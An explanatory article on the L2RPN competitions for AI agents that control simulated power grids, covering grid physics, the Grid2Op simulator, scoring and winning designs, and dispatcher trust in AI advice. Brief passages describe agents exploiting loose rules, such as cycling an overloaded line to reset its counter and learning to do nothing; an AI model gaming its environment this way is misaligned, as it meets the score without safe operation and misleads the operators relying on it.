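# Learning to Run a Power Network: AI agents for grid control and whether dispatchers can judge their advice

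## What does a grid dispatcher do, and where could an AI assistant help?

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which computer programs keep a simulated electricity grid running. RTE, the company that runs the French high-voltage grid, began the series in 2019 to see whether software could learn part of the job that dispatchers (many papers call them operators) do in control rooms. Dispatchers work for transmission system operators (TSOs), such as RTE or TenneT in the Netherlands. Related research uses the same kind of software as an assistant. It recommends one or more actions, and the dispatcher accepts, changes or refuses the recommendation. The assistant's value therefore depends partly on how good its recommendations are and partly on whether the dispatcher can tell a good one from a bad one.

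### Why one overloaded line matters

Generators feed power into the grid, customers draw it out, and in between it divides among all available paths, with more flowing along paths of lower resistance. So a dispatcher cannot send power from a particular plant to a particular city. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), the white paper for the 2020 competition, treats the resistance of each line as fixed, since nobody in a control room can change it. Dispatchers can change which lines are in service, how those lines connect at the substations, and how much each generator produces.

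Dispatchers must keep production equal to consumption, voltage within about 10% of its nominal value, and every line and transformer within its thermal limit. L2RPN, at least as Kelly and colleagues set it up, focuses on the thermal limit, and the simulator handles the other two constraints. Congestion means that a line or transformer is over its thermal limit or is expected to exceed it.

The limit on a line's current comes from heat. Heating grows with the square of the current, so 20% too much current produces 44% more heat. The metal expands and the line sags, and if it sags far enough, the current jumps to the ground. Protection equipment therefore disconnects a line that stays overloaded for too long. The power it carried then spreads over the remaining lines, and if one of those was already close to its limit, it overloads and disconnects too. Engineers call this a cascade, and it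 can end in a blackout. Kelly and colleagues attribute the 2003 North American blackout to sagging lines. Dispatchers usually have a little time to act, because a line can run above its limit for a short while.

Lightning can disconnect a line without warning, so TSOs work to the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. In an invented example, two parallel lines form the only route between two places, and each carries 60 MW against a limit of 100 MW. If one trips, its 60 MW moves to the other, which then carries 120 MW. The pair therefore breaks the rule even while both lines are in service and neither is overloaded. To comply, each line can carry at most 50 MW, half its limit.

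*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes how a tool from Elia Group, which owns TSOs in Belgium and Germany, checks the rule. For each line $e$, the tool computes the flow $f_e^{(o)}$ under every outage $o$ and compares the largest magnitude, $f_e^{\max} = \max_o |f_e^{(o)}|$, with the line's limit $\bar f_e$. The grid satisfies the rule if $f_e^{\max} \le \bar f_e$ for every line. The sum of the excesses, $\sum_e \max(f_e^{\max} - \bar f_e, 0)$, measures how bad the congestion is. For the two parallel lines, it is 40 MW, 20 MW for each.

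### The remedies and what they cost

Kelly and colleagues rank the remedies from least to most costly: switching a line in or out, splitting or coupling the busbars of a substation, redispatching generation, and disconnecting customers.

Switching lines and splitting busbars are called topology actions because they change the grid's connections but not production. A busbar is the heavy conductor inside a substation to which lines, generators and loads attach. Many substations have two or more, with a switch called a coupler between them. While the coupler is closed, the busbars act as one electrical node. If the dispatcher moves some of the lines to another busbar and then opens the coupler, the substation becomes two nodes, which changes the paths power can take.

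This example, again with invented numbers, shows how that can relieve a line. Two generators at one substation produce 100 MW each for a single city, and two lines run from the substation to the city. Line A resists the flow a third as much as line B, so it carries 150 MW and B carries 50 MW. Each line has a limit of 120 MW, so A is overloaded while B has spare capacity. The dispatcher connects generator 1 and line A to one busbar, connects generator 2 and line B to the other, and opens the coupler. Each generator's power can then leave the substation only through its own line, so each line carries 100 MW, and neither generator has changed its output.

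But each busbar now depends on a single line, so if A trips, generator 1 loses its only route to the city. (The unsplit substation also broke the N-1 rule, since if either line had tripped, the other would have had to carry 200 MW.) The optimisation model in *Transferable Graph Learning for Transmission Congestion Management via Busbar Splitting* (2025) avoids single-line busbars by requiring at least two lines on each busbar of a split substation.

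In redispatch, the TSO pays some generators to produce more and others to produce less, so that less power crosses the congested line. In Germany that often means turning down wind turbines in the north, which is called curtailment, and turning up coal or gas plants in the south. Electricity customers cover the payments through their grid fees. Congestion management cost almost €3.1 billion in 2025, and curtailment took 3.5% of the country's renewable output, according to cash-online's *Wind- und Solarstrom*, a news report on figures from the German grid regulator. Compensation for curtailed wind and solar farms is a fairly small part of the bill. It came to €435 million in 2025, against €1,178 million for redispatching conventional plants and €1,367 million for keeping reserve plants ready and calling on them, according to a breakdown published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament.

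Disconnecting customers, or load shedding, comes last because of what it does to homes, businesses and hospitals.

Topology actions seldom make redispatch unnecessary, but they can reduce it. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization* (Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke, 2026), a study done with the four German TSOs, describes one forecast hour in which a single outage would have pushed two circuits to 132% and 130% of their limits. In simulation, clearing these overloads by redispatch alone took more than 1 GWh. Opening two couplers, which separated one substation into three busbars, reduced the loadings to 107% and 110%. Redispatch was still needed to clear the remaining overloads, at a simulated cost 20.4% lower than without the switching. The switching also brought the voltage difference across the open couplers to 14.2 kV under an outage, just under the study's 15 kV limit. A dispatcher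 would still have had to approve the action.

In simulations of 71 past operating days, an earlier version of Donkiewicz and colleagues' program, which could open lines but not split substations, cut redispatch volume by about 7% compared with no topology optimisation. They point out that dispatchers already switch lines, so the 7% is not a saving over current practice.

### How dispatchers decide today

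German law requires TSOs to use cheap grid measures before redispatch. Donkiewicz and colleagues report that German TSOs use algorithms to optimise redispatch and the settings of certain transformers, but still often work out topology actions by hand.

Much of this work happens ahead of time, when planners forecast the flows, look for congestion and propose remedies. At the two transmission system operators where Elia Group is testing its tool, planners find suitable topologies from experience and then check them with a power-flow study. Westerbeck and colleagues estimate that this manual step takes about 45 minutes in Germany and under 30 minutes in Belgium. It has to finish before the main redispatch planning starts.

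Dispatchers work in a similar way in real time. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), from RTE's research department, describes RTE dispatchers who have live measurements, forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours, the previous day's plans and a simulator. When they see a problem coming, they mostly look for solutions by hand, starting with what their experience suggests, and test the promising one in the simulator before acting. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, similarly describes dispatchers who rely on predetermined procedures and their own experience.

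Timing makes the choice harder. Switching a line is quick, but a power plant can take hours to start, so some remedies work only if the dispatcher starts them before the problem occurs. Marot and colleagues give an example in which the forecast at 7:00 shows two possible incidents. The first is in one area around 9:00, and three remedies would still work afterwards. The second is in another area around 8:30, and its only remedy must be started within a couple of minutes. But the forecast for the second area may be wrong, and the remedy may weaken the first area. The problem in the first area may also disappear by itself by 8:00, in which case waiting would have been the best decision.

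Wind and solar power make every part of a dispatcher's job harder. The new plants are often far from the people who use the power, and their output depends on the weather, so power flows in patterns a dispatcher may never have seen. Kelly and colleagues argue that relying on past experience worked while the grid was static and predictable. Marot and colleagues add that familiar solutions may fail in new situations, and that a dispatcher can already need months of manual study to learn an unfamiliar part of the grid.

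A dispatcher cannot get far by simulating more options by hand, because there are too many. Westerbeck and colleagues count up to $2^{n-1}$ ways to divide a substation's $n$ connected elements between two nodes. That is 512 for ten elements, and more than 260,000 for two such substations together. A dispatcher also cannot safely test switches one at a time and keep those that help. Suppose two overloaded parallel lines connect two regions. Opening one increases the overload on the other, while opening both can push the power onto other routes and clear the problem. Donkiewicz and colleagues found the best pair of switching actions for 107 synthetic cases. In 18 cases, neither action appeared in the best single-action solution, and in 28, at least one of the two raised the cost when taken alone.

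### Where an assistant fits

Searching for topologies is the obvious job for software. The Elia Group tool evaluates tens of thousands of topologies per second with a simplified calculation, then checks a varied selection with a full one. Westerbeck and colleagues want results within 15 minutes so that people have time to review them. That review matters because the tool does not check short-circuit currents or dynamic stability (whether the grid settles again after a disturbance), so those checks are left to people.

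Marot and colleagues propose a wider role for the assistant. It would also sort tasks by urgency, show only the information relevant to the current one, and report afterwards how the grid developed following an action, since dispatchers get little of that feedback now. They reject full autonomy because, they argue, only people can currently carry the responsibility and give the explanations that such a system demands. Practice is well behind this proposal. NESO, the British system operator, found that existing topology-optimisation tools were still used only in test environments or for limited control-room support.

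Many of the agents in L2RPN come from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. An agent is a program that reads the state of the grid (flows, production, consumption, which lines are in service) and chooses an action. A simulator then computes the next state and a reward, a number that is high when things go well. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, to maximize the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$. Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$, and the factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum runs over time because a switch in the morning may cause trouble in the evening, and working out which action caused the trouble is one of the hard parts. Agents can't be trained this way on a live grid, so the competitions since 2020 use Grid2Op,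 an open-source simulator. One known failure is that an agent learns to do nothing, because the usual topology is fine most of the time and better ones are rare, as *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) explains. The finished policy is often a neural network, which outputs an action without an explanation.

### Reliance and trust

Dispatchers over-rely on software when they accept advice they should have refused, and under-rely on it when they refuse advice they should have accepted. Wenskovitch and colleagues, drawing on Lee and See's work on trust in automation, use the terms misuse and disuse for roughly these two failures. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the software can do.

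Dispatchers need to calibrate their trust to each recommendation, not just to the assistant's average accuracy. That requires some way to tell sound recommendations from bad ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 of an assistant's 100 recommendations are sound. A dispatcher who accepts all 100 makes 10 errors, all from over-reliance. A second dispatcher knows that the assistant is right nine times in ten and so accepts nine in ten recommendations, but chooses which to refuse at random. On average, this dispatcher makes 18 errors, accepting 9 bad recommendations and refusing 9 sound ones, and catches only one bad recommendation. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Refusing a good topology action may mean paying for redispatch, while accepting a bad one may overload a line.

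Over time, relying on an AI assistant can also weaken dispatchers' ability to judge its advice. Marot and colleagues count over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms. Dispatchers now know their part of the grid in depth, but they may lose that knowledge if they lean on persuasive recommendations, and they would need it most when the software fails.

Researchers can test whether dispatchers like an assistant, understand its advice, or catch its errors, but a good result on one of these does not imply a good result on the others. Liking is the easiest to measure. Wenskovitch and colleagues use a questionnaire on which people rate, from 1 to 5, how reliable, competent and understandable a system seems to them, and they note that perceived accuracy may differ from actual accuracy. To measure understanding, researchers need questions with right and wrong answers,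 such as what a proposed split will do to the flows. Marot and colleagues recommend asking such questions after each task and measuring performance and ease of use separately. To test whether dispatchers catch errors, experimenters can insert a bad recommendation on purpose, called a seeded error, and watch whether anyone objects.

In the German project, Donkiewicz and colleagues presented solutions to seven cases to operating staff from all four transmission system operators (TSOs). The staff judged all seven plausible at first assessment, but remarked that some actions might not always be worth the effort of arranging them with power plant personnel. The TSOs then ran full power-flow checks, and all seven passed. This is good evidence for the optimiser, but the staff weren't shown any wrong proposals, so it is unknown whether they would have rejected one.

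## How does the L2RPN competition work?

L2RPN contestants submit an agent, and the organisers run it on scenarios that were not in its training. No dispatcher takes part, so the agent's choices are applied directly to the simulated grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the edition held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. Each scenario lasted one week in five-minute steps, which gave the agent 2,016 decisions. It had to keep every customer supplied for the whole week, as cheaply as possible.

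### What the agent observes and what it can do

At each step the agent receives the output of every generator, the consumption of every load (a town, say, or a large factory) and the state of every line. The most useful number is the line's loading ratio,

$$\rho_\ell = \frac{I_\ell}{\bar I_\ell},$$

where $I_\ell$ is the current on line $\ell$ and $\bar I_\ell$ is its thermal limit. A line with $\rho = 0.8$ has a fifth of its capacity left, and a line with $\rho$ above 1 is overloaded. According to Grid2Op's *Elements modeled in this environment and their main properties*, the simulator by default compares the limit with the current at one end of the line only. The currents at the two ends differ slightly because of losses, so the other end can be a little over the limit without counting as overloaded.

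The agent also receives the maintenance schedule and the number of steps each line has been overloaded. Grid2Op reads production and consumption from time series that cover the whole scenario, but gives the agent only the current values. The agent can test an action in a built-in simulation before taking it, much as RTE's dispatchers do with theirs. According to Grid2Op's *Available environments*, this simulation covered one step ahead until the 2023 edition extended it to twelve steps, or one hour.

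Agents can open or close lines, move equipment between busbars, and redispatch generators. Since 2022 they can also curtail wind and solar plants and charge or discharge batteries. The NeurIPS 2020 competition offered more than 70,000 discrete actions, nearly all for rearranging substations, plus 40 continuous quantities for generator output. Redispatch is easier than in a control room in that an agent that asks one generator for 10 MW more need not choose which others produce 10 MW less. Grid2Op finds the feasible set of changes closest to the request, given how much each generator can produce and how fast its output can change.

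Grid2Op's *Parameters* lists the limits on what an agent can do. By default, an agent can change one substation and one line per step. A cooldown can also make it wait before changing the same line or substation again. The default cooldown is zero, but the 2020 competition restricted repeated switching because it wears out equipment. If an action breaks a rule, Grid2Op replaces it with a do-nothing action.

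Once the agent has acted, Grid2Op computes the next state in a fixed order:

1. It reads the next production and consumption values from the time series.
2. It adjusts the generators and batteries as the agent asked, within their physical limits.
3. A power-flow solver computes the current on every line.
4. Grid2Op disconnects any line that has been overloaded too long or too heavily, then runs the solver again, and repeats this until no more lines trip.
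5. It updates the overload and cooldown counters and passes the new state to the agent.

Because of the loop in item 4, a whole cascade can happen inside a single five-minute step.

### One overload, step by step

By default, a line can be overloaded for two consecutive steps, and Grid2Op disconnects it on the third. If a line is far above its limit, Grid2Op disconnects it immediately. This threshold is adjustable, and the documentation's example sets it at twice the limit. A line disconnected in either way stays out for at least ten steps, or 50 minutes. Competitions can change these defaults, and Marot, Donnot and colleagues mention a wait of a few hours before an agent could reconnect a lost line.

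Take the two lines to the city from the busbar-splitting example, with 150 MW on line A, 50 MW on line B and a limit of 120 MW on each. (Grid2Op works with current, but MW will do here.) If the agent does nothing, the default rules give this sequence:

| Time | ρ on line A | ρ on line B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 1.25 | 0.42 | A's overload counter goes to 1 |
| 12:05 | 1.25 | 0.42 | A's counter goes to 2 |
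| 12:10 | out | 1.67 | A trips, B takes all 200 MW, and B's counter goes to 1 |
| 12:15 | out | 1.67 | B's counter goes to 2 |
| 12:20 | out | out | B trips, the city loses its supply, and the episode ends |

The agent has two chances to prevent this. An action chosen after the 12:00 reading takes effect at 12:05, and one chosen after the 12:05 reading takes effect at 12:10, just before A would trip. Splitting the busbar at either time puts 100 MW on each line, so $\rho$ falls to 0.83 on both and A's counter returns to zero. After 12:10 it is too late, because A cannot be reconnected before 13:00, B cannot carry 200 MW, and the agent cannot reduce the city's demand.

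The counter resets to zero after a single step below the limit, so an agent can open an overloaded line just before the protection would and close it again as soon as possible. Grid2Op's documentation warns that this is very bad practice in real operations, but the default rules don't prevent it. A cooldown on line switching makes this tactic slower and riskier.

An episode also ends early if the solver finds no solution, if the generators cannot physically produce what the agent's actions require, or if even one load is disconnected. Grid2Op's introductory notebook, *00 Introduction*, notes that an agent can disconnect a load by leaving it on a busbar with no line attached. A dispatcher can disconnect one town to save a region, but an L2RPN agent that does so ends the episode early. Version 1.11.0 of Grid2Op added an option to continue after an agent disconnects a load, according to Ecosyste.ms'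 *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, but it is off by default.

### The operating score

Contestants can train their agents on any reward they like. The organisers rank them by cost. Grid2Op's published code computes the cost of each step as

$$c_t = p_t \,\Delta t\,\left(\text{losses} + \text{redispatch} + \text{curtailment} + \text{battery use}\right),$$

with the four quantities in MW, $\Delta t = 1/12$ of an hour, and $p_t$ the price per MWh of the most expensive generator then running. Redispatch adds up every generator's change, so shifting 10 MW from one plant to another counts as 20 MW. Topology actions cost nothing in themselves. If the grid fails, the code charges all the demand in the remaining steps at the price of the most expensive generator on the grid.

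The total cost $C$ then becomes a score between −100 and 100 by comparison with four reference costs:

- $W$, the cost of a blackout at the very start, scores −100.
- $D$, the cost of doing nothing, including any blackout that follows, scores 0.
- $N$, the cost of completing the scenario, scores 80. The code gets this figure from an agent that only reconnects lines, on a grid where overloads never trip anything.
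- $B$, the cost after a further saving of about 20%, scores 100.

Between these points the score follows straight lines:

$$
\text{score} =
\begin{cases}
80 + 20\,\dfrac{N-C}{N-B} & \text{if } B \le C \le N,\\[2ex]
80\,\dfrac{D-C}{D-N} & \text{if } N \le C \le D,\\[2ex]
-100\,\dfrac{C-D}{W-D} & \text{if } D \le C \le W.
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose demand is 1,000 MW all week, losses are 20 MW, and every MWh costs €50. Completing the week with no redispatch costs $N$ = €168,000, all of it losses. A blackout at the start costs $W$ = €8.4 million. Doing nothing leads to a blackout after two days, so $D$ is €48,000 of losses plus €6 million of unserved demand. An agent that survives for five days pays €120,000 for losses and €2.4 million for unserved demand, or €2.52 million in total. Its score is

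$$80 \times \frac{6.048 - 2.52}{6.048 - 0.168} = 48.$$

An agent that fails after one day, sooner than if it had done nothing, scores −50. An agent that completes the week but spends €100,000 on redispatch scores 78.6.

Grid2Op's published code for the 2020 score favours survival even more than this example suggests. It converts MW to MWh when it prices losses and redispatch, but not when it prices unserved demand, which therefore counts twelve times as much as it would with the conversion. Under this code, the scores of 48 and −50 stay the same, but the agent that spent €100,000 on redispatch scores 79.9. So in scenarios where doing nothing fails, the score mostly measures how long the agent keeps the grid running and hardly depends on what it spends.

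The code also seems to have a bug that affects the top of the scale. It should compute losses as production minus consumption, but it reads the consumption data twice, so the losses come out as zero. $B$ is then zero too, although every real grid has losses. If the competition server ran the same code, an agent that completed a week 20% more cheaply than $N$ scored 84 instead of 100.

Finishing a scenario doesn't guarantee a good score either. In *0 Score Issue*, a May 2020 post on the competition forum, djmax008 (2020) asked why an agent had completed a scenario and scored zero. An organiser replied that doing nothing would also have completed it, and that the agent had not reduced the operating cost. In such a scenario the code drops the 80-point mark, and the agent can gain points only by cutting costs.

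For the final ranking in 2020, the organisers averaged each agent's scores over 24 hidden weeks, two from each month. They chose these weeks to cover typical difficulties such as high demand or high renewable output. An agent that needed more than 30 minutes of computing time scored −100.

### The editions from 2019 to 2023

Most editions take their names from the conferences that hosted them. The table gives participation where the organisers published a figure.

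| Edition | Simulated grid | What was new | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJCNN, 2019 | 14 substations, 20 lines | First edition, a feasibility test | 100, about 15 of them very active |
| WCCI, 2020 | 36 substations, 59 lines | First on Grid2Op; line maintenance | – |
| NeurIPS, 2020, Robustness track | 36 substations, 59 lines | An opponent that disconnects lines | Over 300 in both tracks |
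| NeurIPS, 2020, Adaptability track | 118 substations, 186 lines | An energy mix that differs from training | (see above) |
| ICAPS, 2021 | 36 substations, 59 lines | Warnings to the operator | – |
| WCCI, 2022 | 118 substations, 186 lines | Near carbon-free mix, batteries, curtailment | – |
| Paris Region AI Challenge, 2023 | 118 substations, 186 lines | Simultaneous attacks in three areas, a new form of warning, a test on a second simulator | – |

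The opponent in the Robustness track was a simple program that disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. These disconnections represented the lightning strikes and equipment failures that the N-1 rule guards against. In the Adaptability track, contestants trained on five energy mixes with renewable shares from 10% to 30%, and the organisers tested the agents on undisclosed mixes within that range.

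The 2021 edition, which the L2RPN website lists as "L2RPN with trust", was the first to reward an agent for alerting a human. Grid2Op's scoring code for it gives the operating score a weight of 70% and the warnings 30%. (How the organisers score warnings is the subject of a later section.)

RTE built the 2022 edition around its scenarios for a carbon-neutral France in 2050. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated year in which fossil fuels produce less than 3% of the electricity. Contestants received 32 years of such data for training, and their agents could use seven batteries. With little controllable fossil generation left, agents had to rely on the batteries and curtailment for some of the control that gas and coal plants had provided.

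RTE organised the 2023 edition with the Île-de-France region, which funded it, and based it on the energy mix expected in France in 2035. The organisers divided the grid into three areas. The opponent could now attack one line in each area at the same time, so the agent was allowed to change one line and one substation per area at every step. Contestants also had to limit carbon emissions and raise an alert when they expected that the agent could not handle the loss of a line.

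The final score in 2023 had three parts: operating cost, use of renewables and quality of the alerts. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, Artelys, lists these scores for the top three contestants. The totals fit weights of 60%, 15% and 25%. With these weights, Artelys' lead over the runner-up on alerts (61.13 against 48.97) outweighed its slightly lower operating score (61.52 against 61.93) and much lower renewables score.

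The 2023 competition grid is the newest in Grid2Op's list of environments, and other projects have reused it. In a later challenge from IRT SystemX, a French research institute, contestants train models on this grid, according to its *PowerGrid Dataset*. The models predict power flows rather than control the grid, and IRT SystemX's *Evaluation* includes checks on whether the predictions obey physics, such as whether a disconnected line carries no power. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for infrastructure networks, also uses the 2023 grid, and its *grid2op scenario* includes a version that distorts the observations before the agent receives them.

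### What the simulator leaves out

The competition differs most from a control room in its goal. Neither Grid2Op's default rules nor the operating cost includes the N-1 rule. An agent can spend all week one failure away from a blackout and lose no points if that failure never happens. The opponent makes this riskier, but it attacks only some lines and only some of the time. An agent with a high score may therefore recommend a topology that a dispatcher would have to refuse.

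The simulation includes voltage, but the agent's task does not involve controlling it. The default solver computes voltages, and the agent can read them. However, the protections act only on current, and no documented check ends an episode when voltage leaves its permitted band. The time series or an automatic controller sets the generators' voltages, and the agent has no action that sets them.

According to its documentation, Grid2Op contains no grid equations of its own, so the physics depends on the solver plugged into it. The competitions used steady-state solvers, which compute where the flows settle after a switch but not how they change on the way, so they cannot show oscillations or a dip in frequency after a power plant fails. The documentation suggests plugging in a simulator that follows the grid through time and reports every five minutes, but that part of the page is still marked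 "TODO".

The competition represents neighbouring grids as loads, if at all. The 118-substation grid has no connections to other grids. The organisers cut the 36-substation grid out of it and replaced each connecting line with a load, which is negative when power flows in. These loads follow their time series whatever the agent does. On a real interconnected grid, switching near the border also changes the flows in the neighbouring grid and may push power back along another route.

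An agent can take any action without telephoning plant personnel to arrange it. Redispatch starts at the next step, limited only by how fast the generator can change its output. Grid2Op has data fields for start-up costs and minimum running times but does not currently use them, so an agent never has to deal with a plant that takes hours to start. Even in 2023, when there were three areas, a single agent controlled all of them and had nobody to coordinate with.

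Agents also lack several ordinary remedies. The documented actions do not include adjusting a transformer's settings, because Grid2Op treats transformers as lines. Agents cannot pay customers to use less power, and according to Grid2Op's *A grid, a graph*, they cannot leave a line connected at only one end.

The 2023 organisers tested how agents cope with a change of simulator in the Sim2Real track. Contestants trained their agents on a simple simulator, and the organisers then ran them on a more realistic one that the contestants had not seen. Artelys reports that its agent's score, excluding the alert component, fell from 66.24 to 61.74 and recovered to 63.29 after some retraining on the new simulator. The loss is modest, but this is the company's own figure for one agent, and the more realistic simulator still used a synthetic grid.

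## How do the winning agents choose actions, and how well do they perform?

The 2020 L2RPN rules allowed agents 30 minutes of computing, apparently for all 24 test weeks together, or about 37 milliseconds per step. In that time an agent has to pick from tens of thousands of actions, and most of the ideas in the winning designs are ways to choose among that many actions so quickly.

### How many actions are there?

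Take a substation with eight connected elements, say five lines, two loads and a generator. By the count in the first section, there are $2^7 = 128$ ways to divide them between two busbars. A few of the 128 leave loads or generators without a line, which ends the episode. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the number that remain as

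$$2^{n-1} - (2^{m} - 1),$$

where $n$ is the number of connected elements and $m$ is the number that are not lines. For this substation that is $128 - 7 = 121$. (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, get 55 for a substation with four lines and three other elements, where this formula gives 57. Their version seems to have lost a pair of brackets.)

By the survey's count, the 14-substation grid has 178 busbar-splitting actions, the 36-substation grid has 66,810, and the 118-substation grid of 2022 has 72,957. Almost all of the increase from 178 to 66,810 comes from a single large substation, which can have more than 65,000 configurations. An agent can usually change only one substation per step, so a remedy that involves three substations takes three steps. On the 36-substation grid, there are about $3 \times 10^{14}$ sequences of that length.

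Teams therefore cut the list before the contest. Marot, Donnot and colleagues report that all the leading teams at NeurIPS 2020 ended up with at most 1,000 actions. A team typically runs a slow search offline over many simulated overloads and keeps the actions that work best most often. The short list may omit the one action an unusual overload needs. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) found that their agent learned faster and more steadily on the 14-substation grid with 203 actions than with 82.

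### The winners of 2019 and spring 2020

In 2019 agents could only switch lines and split busbars. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), the reinforcement-learning entries did best. Van der Sar and colleagues describe two winning designs. One chose actions using only its trained neural network. The other did nothing until a line's loading passed a threshold, $\rho = 0.885$. Its network then estimated each action's future reward, and the agent simulated the most promising few before choosing one. Nearly every later winner has used some version of the threshold and the simulated candidates.

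A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won the WCCI contest in spring 2020, the first contest to use a 36-substation grid. The team called its agent a semi-Markov afterstate actor-critic.

"Semi-Markov" refers to the timing of decisions. An ordinary agent makes a decision every five minutes, and since the grid is usually fine, most of those decisions teach it nothing. The KAIST agent decides only when a line passes the threshold (0.9 here), and it treats everything until the next such moment as one long step. If that takes $k$ ordinary steps, the action earns

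$$R = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j}.$$

If the reward is 1 for every step the grid survives, and we ignore the discount $\gamma$, a split that keeps the grid quiet for three hours earns 36, while one that holds for five minutes earns 1. This difference lets the agent learn to distinguish lasting fixes from temporary ones.

The KAIST agent learns how good each topology is in the afterstate, which is the grid just after the agent's switching and before production and consumption change. Its network therefore does not need a separate output for each of 66,810 actions. The agent picks a goal topology and then makes the individual switches needed to reach it. It uses an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses and another estimates how well things should go from there. The first network learns from the difference between that estimate and the outcome. A simple rule reconnects any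 disconnected line as soon as possible.

KAIST's approach did badly in the NeurIPS contest later that year, although Marot, Donnot and colleagues note that the team was not very active in it.

### How Baidu and Huawei approached NeurIPS 2020

The Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks with a team that had no background in power systems. Its agent used a neural network with a few million parameters to assign a probability to each of 1,000 actions. The agent then simulated the few most probable actions and chose the one that left the lines at the lowest risk of overload.

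That last stage makes the network hard to train. The usual method calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the result, but picking the best of several simulated actions makes the result jump instead of changing smoothly. Baidu switched to an evolutionary method, which makes many randomly altered copies of the network, runs each one through scenarios, and shifts the parameters towards the copies that kept the grid running longest. Baidu introduced this ten days before the end of the contest, when the leading teams were all stuck at about 45 points, and gained roughly 10 points.

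Huawei's team trained its agent in four stages, named after people in a school. The Teacher searched the full list of actions offline and kept 208. The Tutor then ran the grid with those 208, simulating them whenever there was trouble and taking the best. The Junior, a neural network, learned to imitate the Tutor. Finally, the Senior started from the Junior's parameters and improved by trial and error, using a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

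PPO limits how far the policy can move in one round of training. Let $\hat A$ be how much better an action turned out than the critic expected, and let $r$ be the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(r\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\right),$$

where the clip function holds $r$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if an action had a 10% probability and turned out well, the algorithm gains nothing by raising it above 12% in that round. A few lucky episodes therefore cannot overturn the policy.

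Huawei's scores at each stage give a rare look at what each part contributed. The search with the short list scored 40 to 45, the network trained to imitate it scored 40, and the final agent scored close to 50. Training by trial and error therefore raised the network's score by about 10 points, which put it about 5 to 10 points above the search. On the final leaderboard the agent scored 46.89, which may be only about two points above the search.

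### What the 2020 scores show

On the score described in the previous section, 0 means doing nothing and 80 means completing every week without reducing costs any further.

| Entry | How it chose actions | Robustness | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Learned policy, then simulation | 59.26 | 51.06 |
| Huawei (binbinchen) | Learned policy, then simulation | 46.89 | – |
| kunjietang | Simulation of about 200 listed actions, no learning | – | 49.32 |
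| State Grid of China | Learned values, then simulation | 44.62 | 49.26 |
| tlEEmCES | Simulation of a short list, no learning | 41.38 | – |
| Organisers' expert system | Rules and simulation | about 25 | – |
| Do nothing | – | 0 | 0 |

The organisers say the same four companies led both tracks in the same order, so the kunjietang entry was apparently Huawei's too. If so, Huawei used a learning agent in one track and none in the other, where it still finished within two points of Baidu. The tlEEmCES entry, which placed fifth, used a conventional optimiser for redispatch. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) also points out that the top five in each track included a purely rule-based agent. Learning clearly helped most in the Robustness track, where Baidu led by more than 12 points.

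No agent scored close to 80 points, and none won the last 20, which were for reducing the cost of losses. In the Robustness track, the leading agents all failed in nine of the 24 weeks, mostly in winter, when consumption is high. The organisers reviewed those nine and judged that four were winnable with topology actions alone, three also needed redispatch, and two were nearly impossible without voltage control or load shedding, which the agents did not have. In the Adaptability track, the leading agents all failed in seven weeks, three of which began with so many overloads that failure was unavoidable. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) still put the failure rate of the best agents at over 30% of test scenarios.

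Performance also depended heavily on whether an agent had trained against an opponent that disconnects lines. An earlier Baidu agent, trained for the WCCI contest, scored 58.21 on that contest's scenarios but 19.10 on the NeurIPS scenarios, which include such an opponent. The Baidu agent that had trained against the opponent scored 71.21 on the WCCI scenarios and 61.05 on the NeurIPS ones, so this training improved performance even on scenarios without an opponent.

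### Searching a tree of actions

The 2021 winner reused Baidu's network and action list and added fallbacks. If no single topology action cleared an overload, the agent tried a sequence of them, then redispatch, and finally disconnecting a line. The runner-up's control strategy involved no learning. Whenever the grid was in danger, it simulated Huawei's 208 actions and chose the one that left the lowest maximum loading.

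An approach based on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, came third that year and won in 2022. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in simulation and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Zetto and colleagues adapted the 2022 design and describe how it works:

1. The search starts when a line passes a loading of 0.98. The root of the tree is the current state of the grid.
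2. The agent follows the branches down from the root, choosing an action at each point, until it reaches a state that the tree does not contain yet.
3. The simulator runs the grid forward, doing nothing, until a line passes the threshold again. That state becomes a new point in the tree.
4. The search stops after a fixed number of simulations (250 in their basic version), or earlier if enough branches have led to a long quiet period.
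5. The agent takes the first action of the branch that kept the grid alive longest.

In item 2, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

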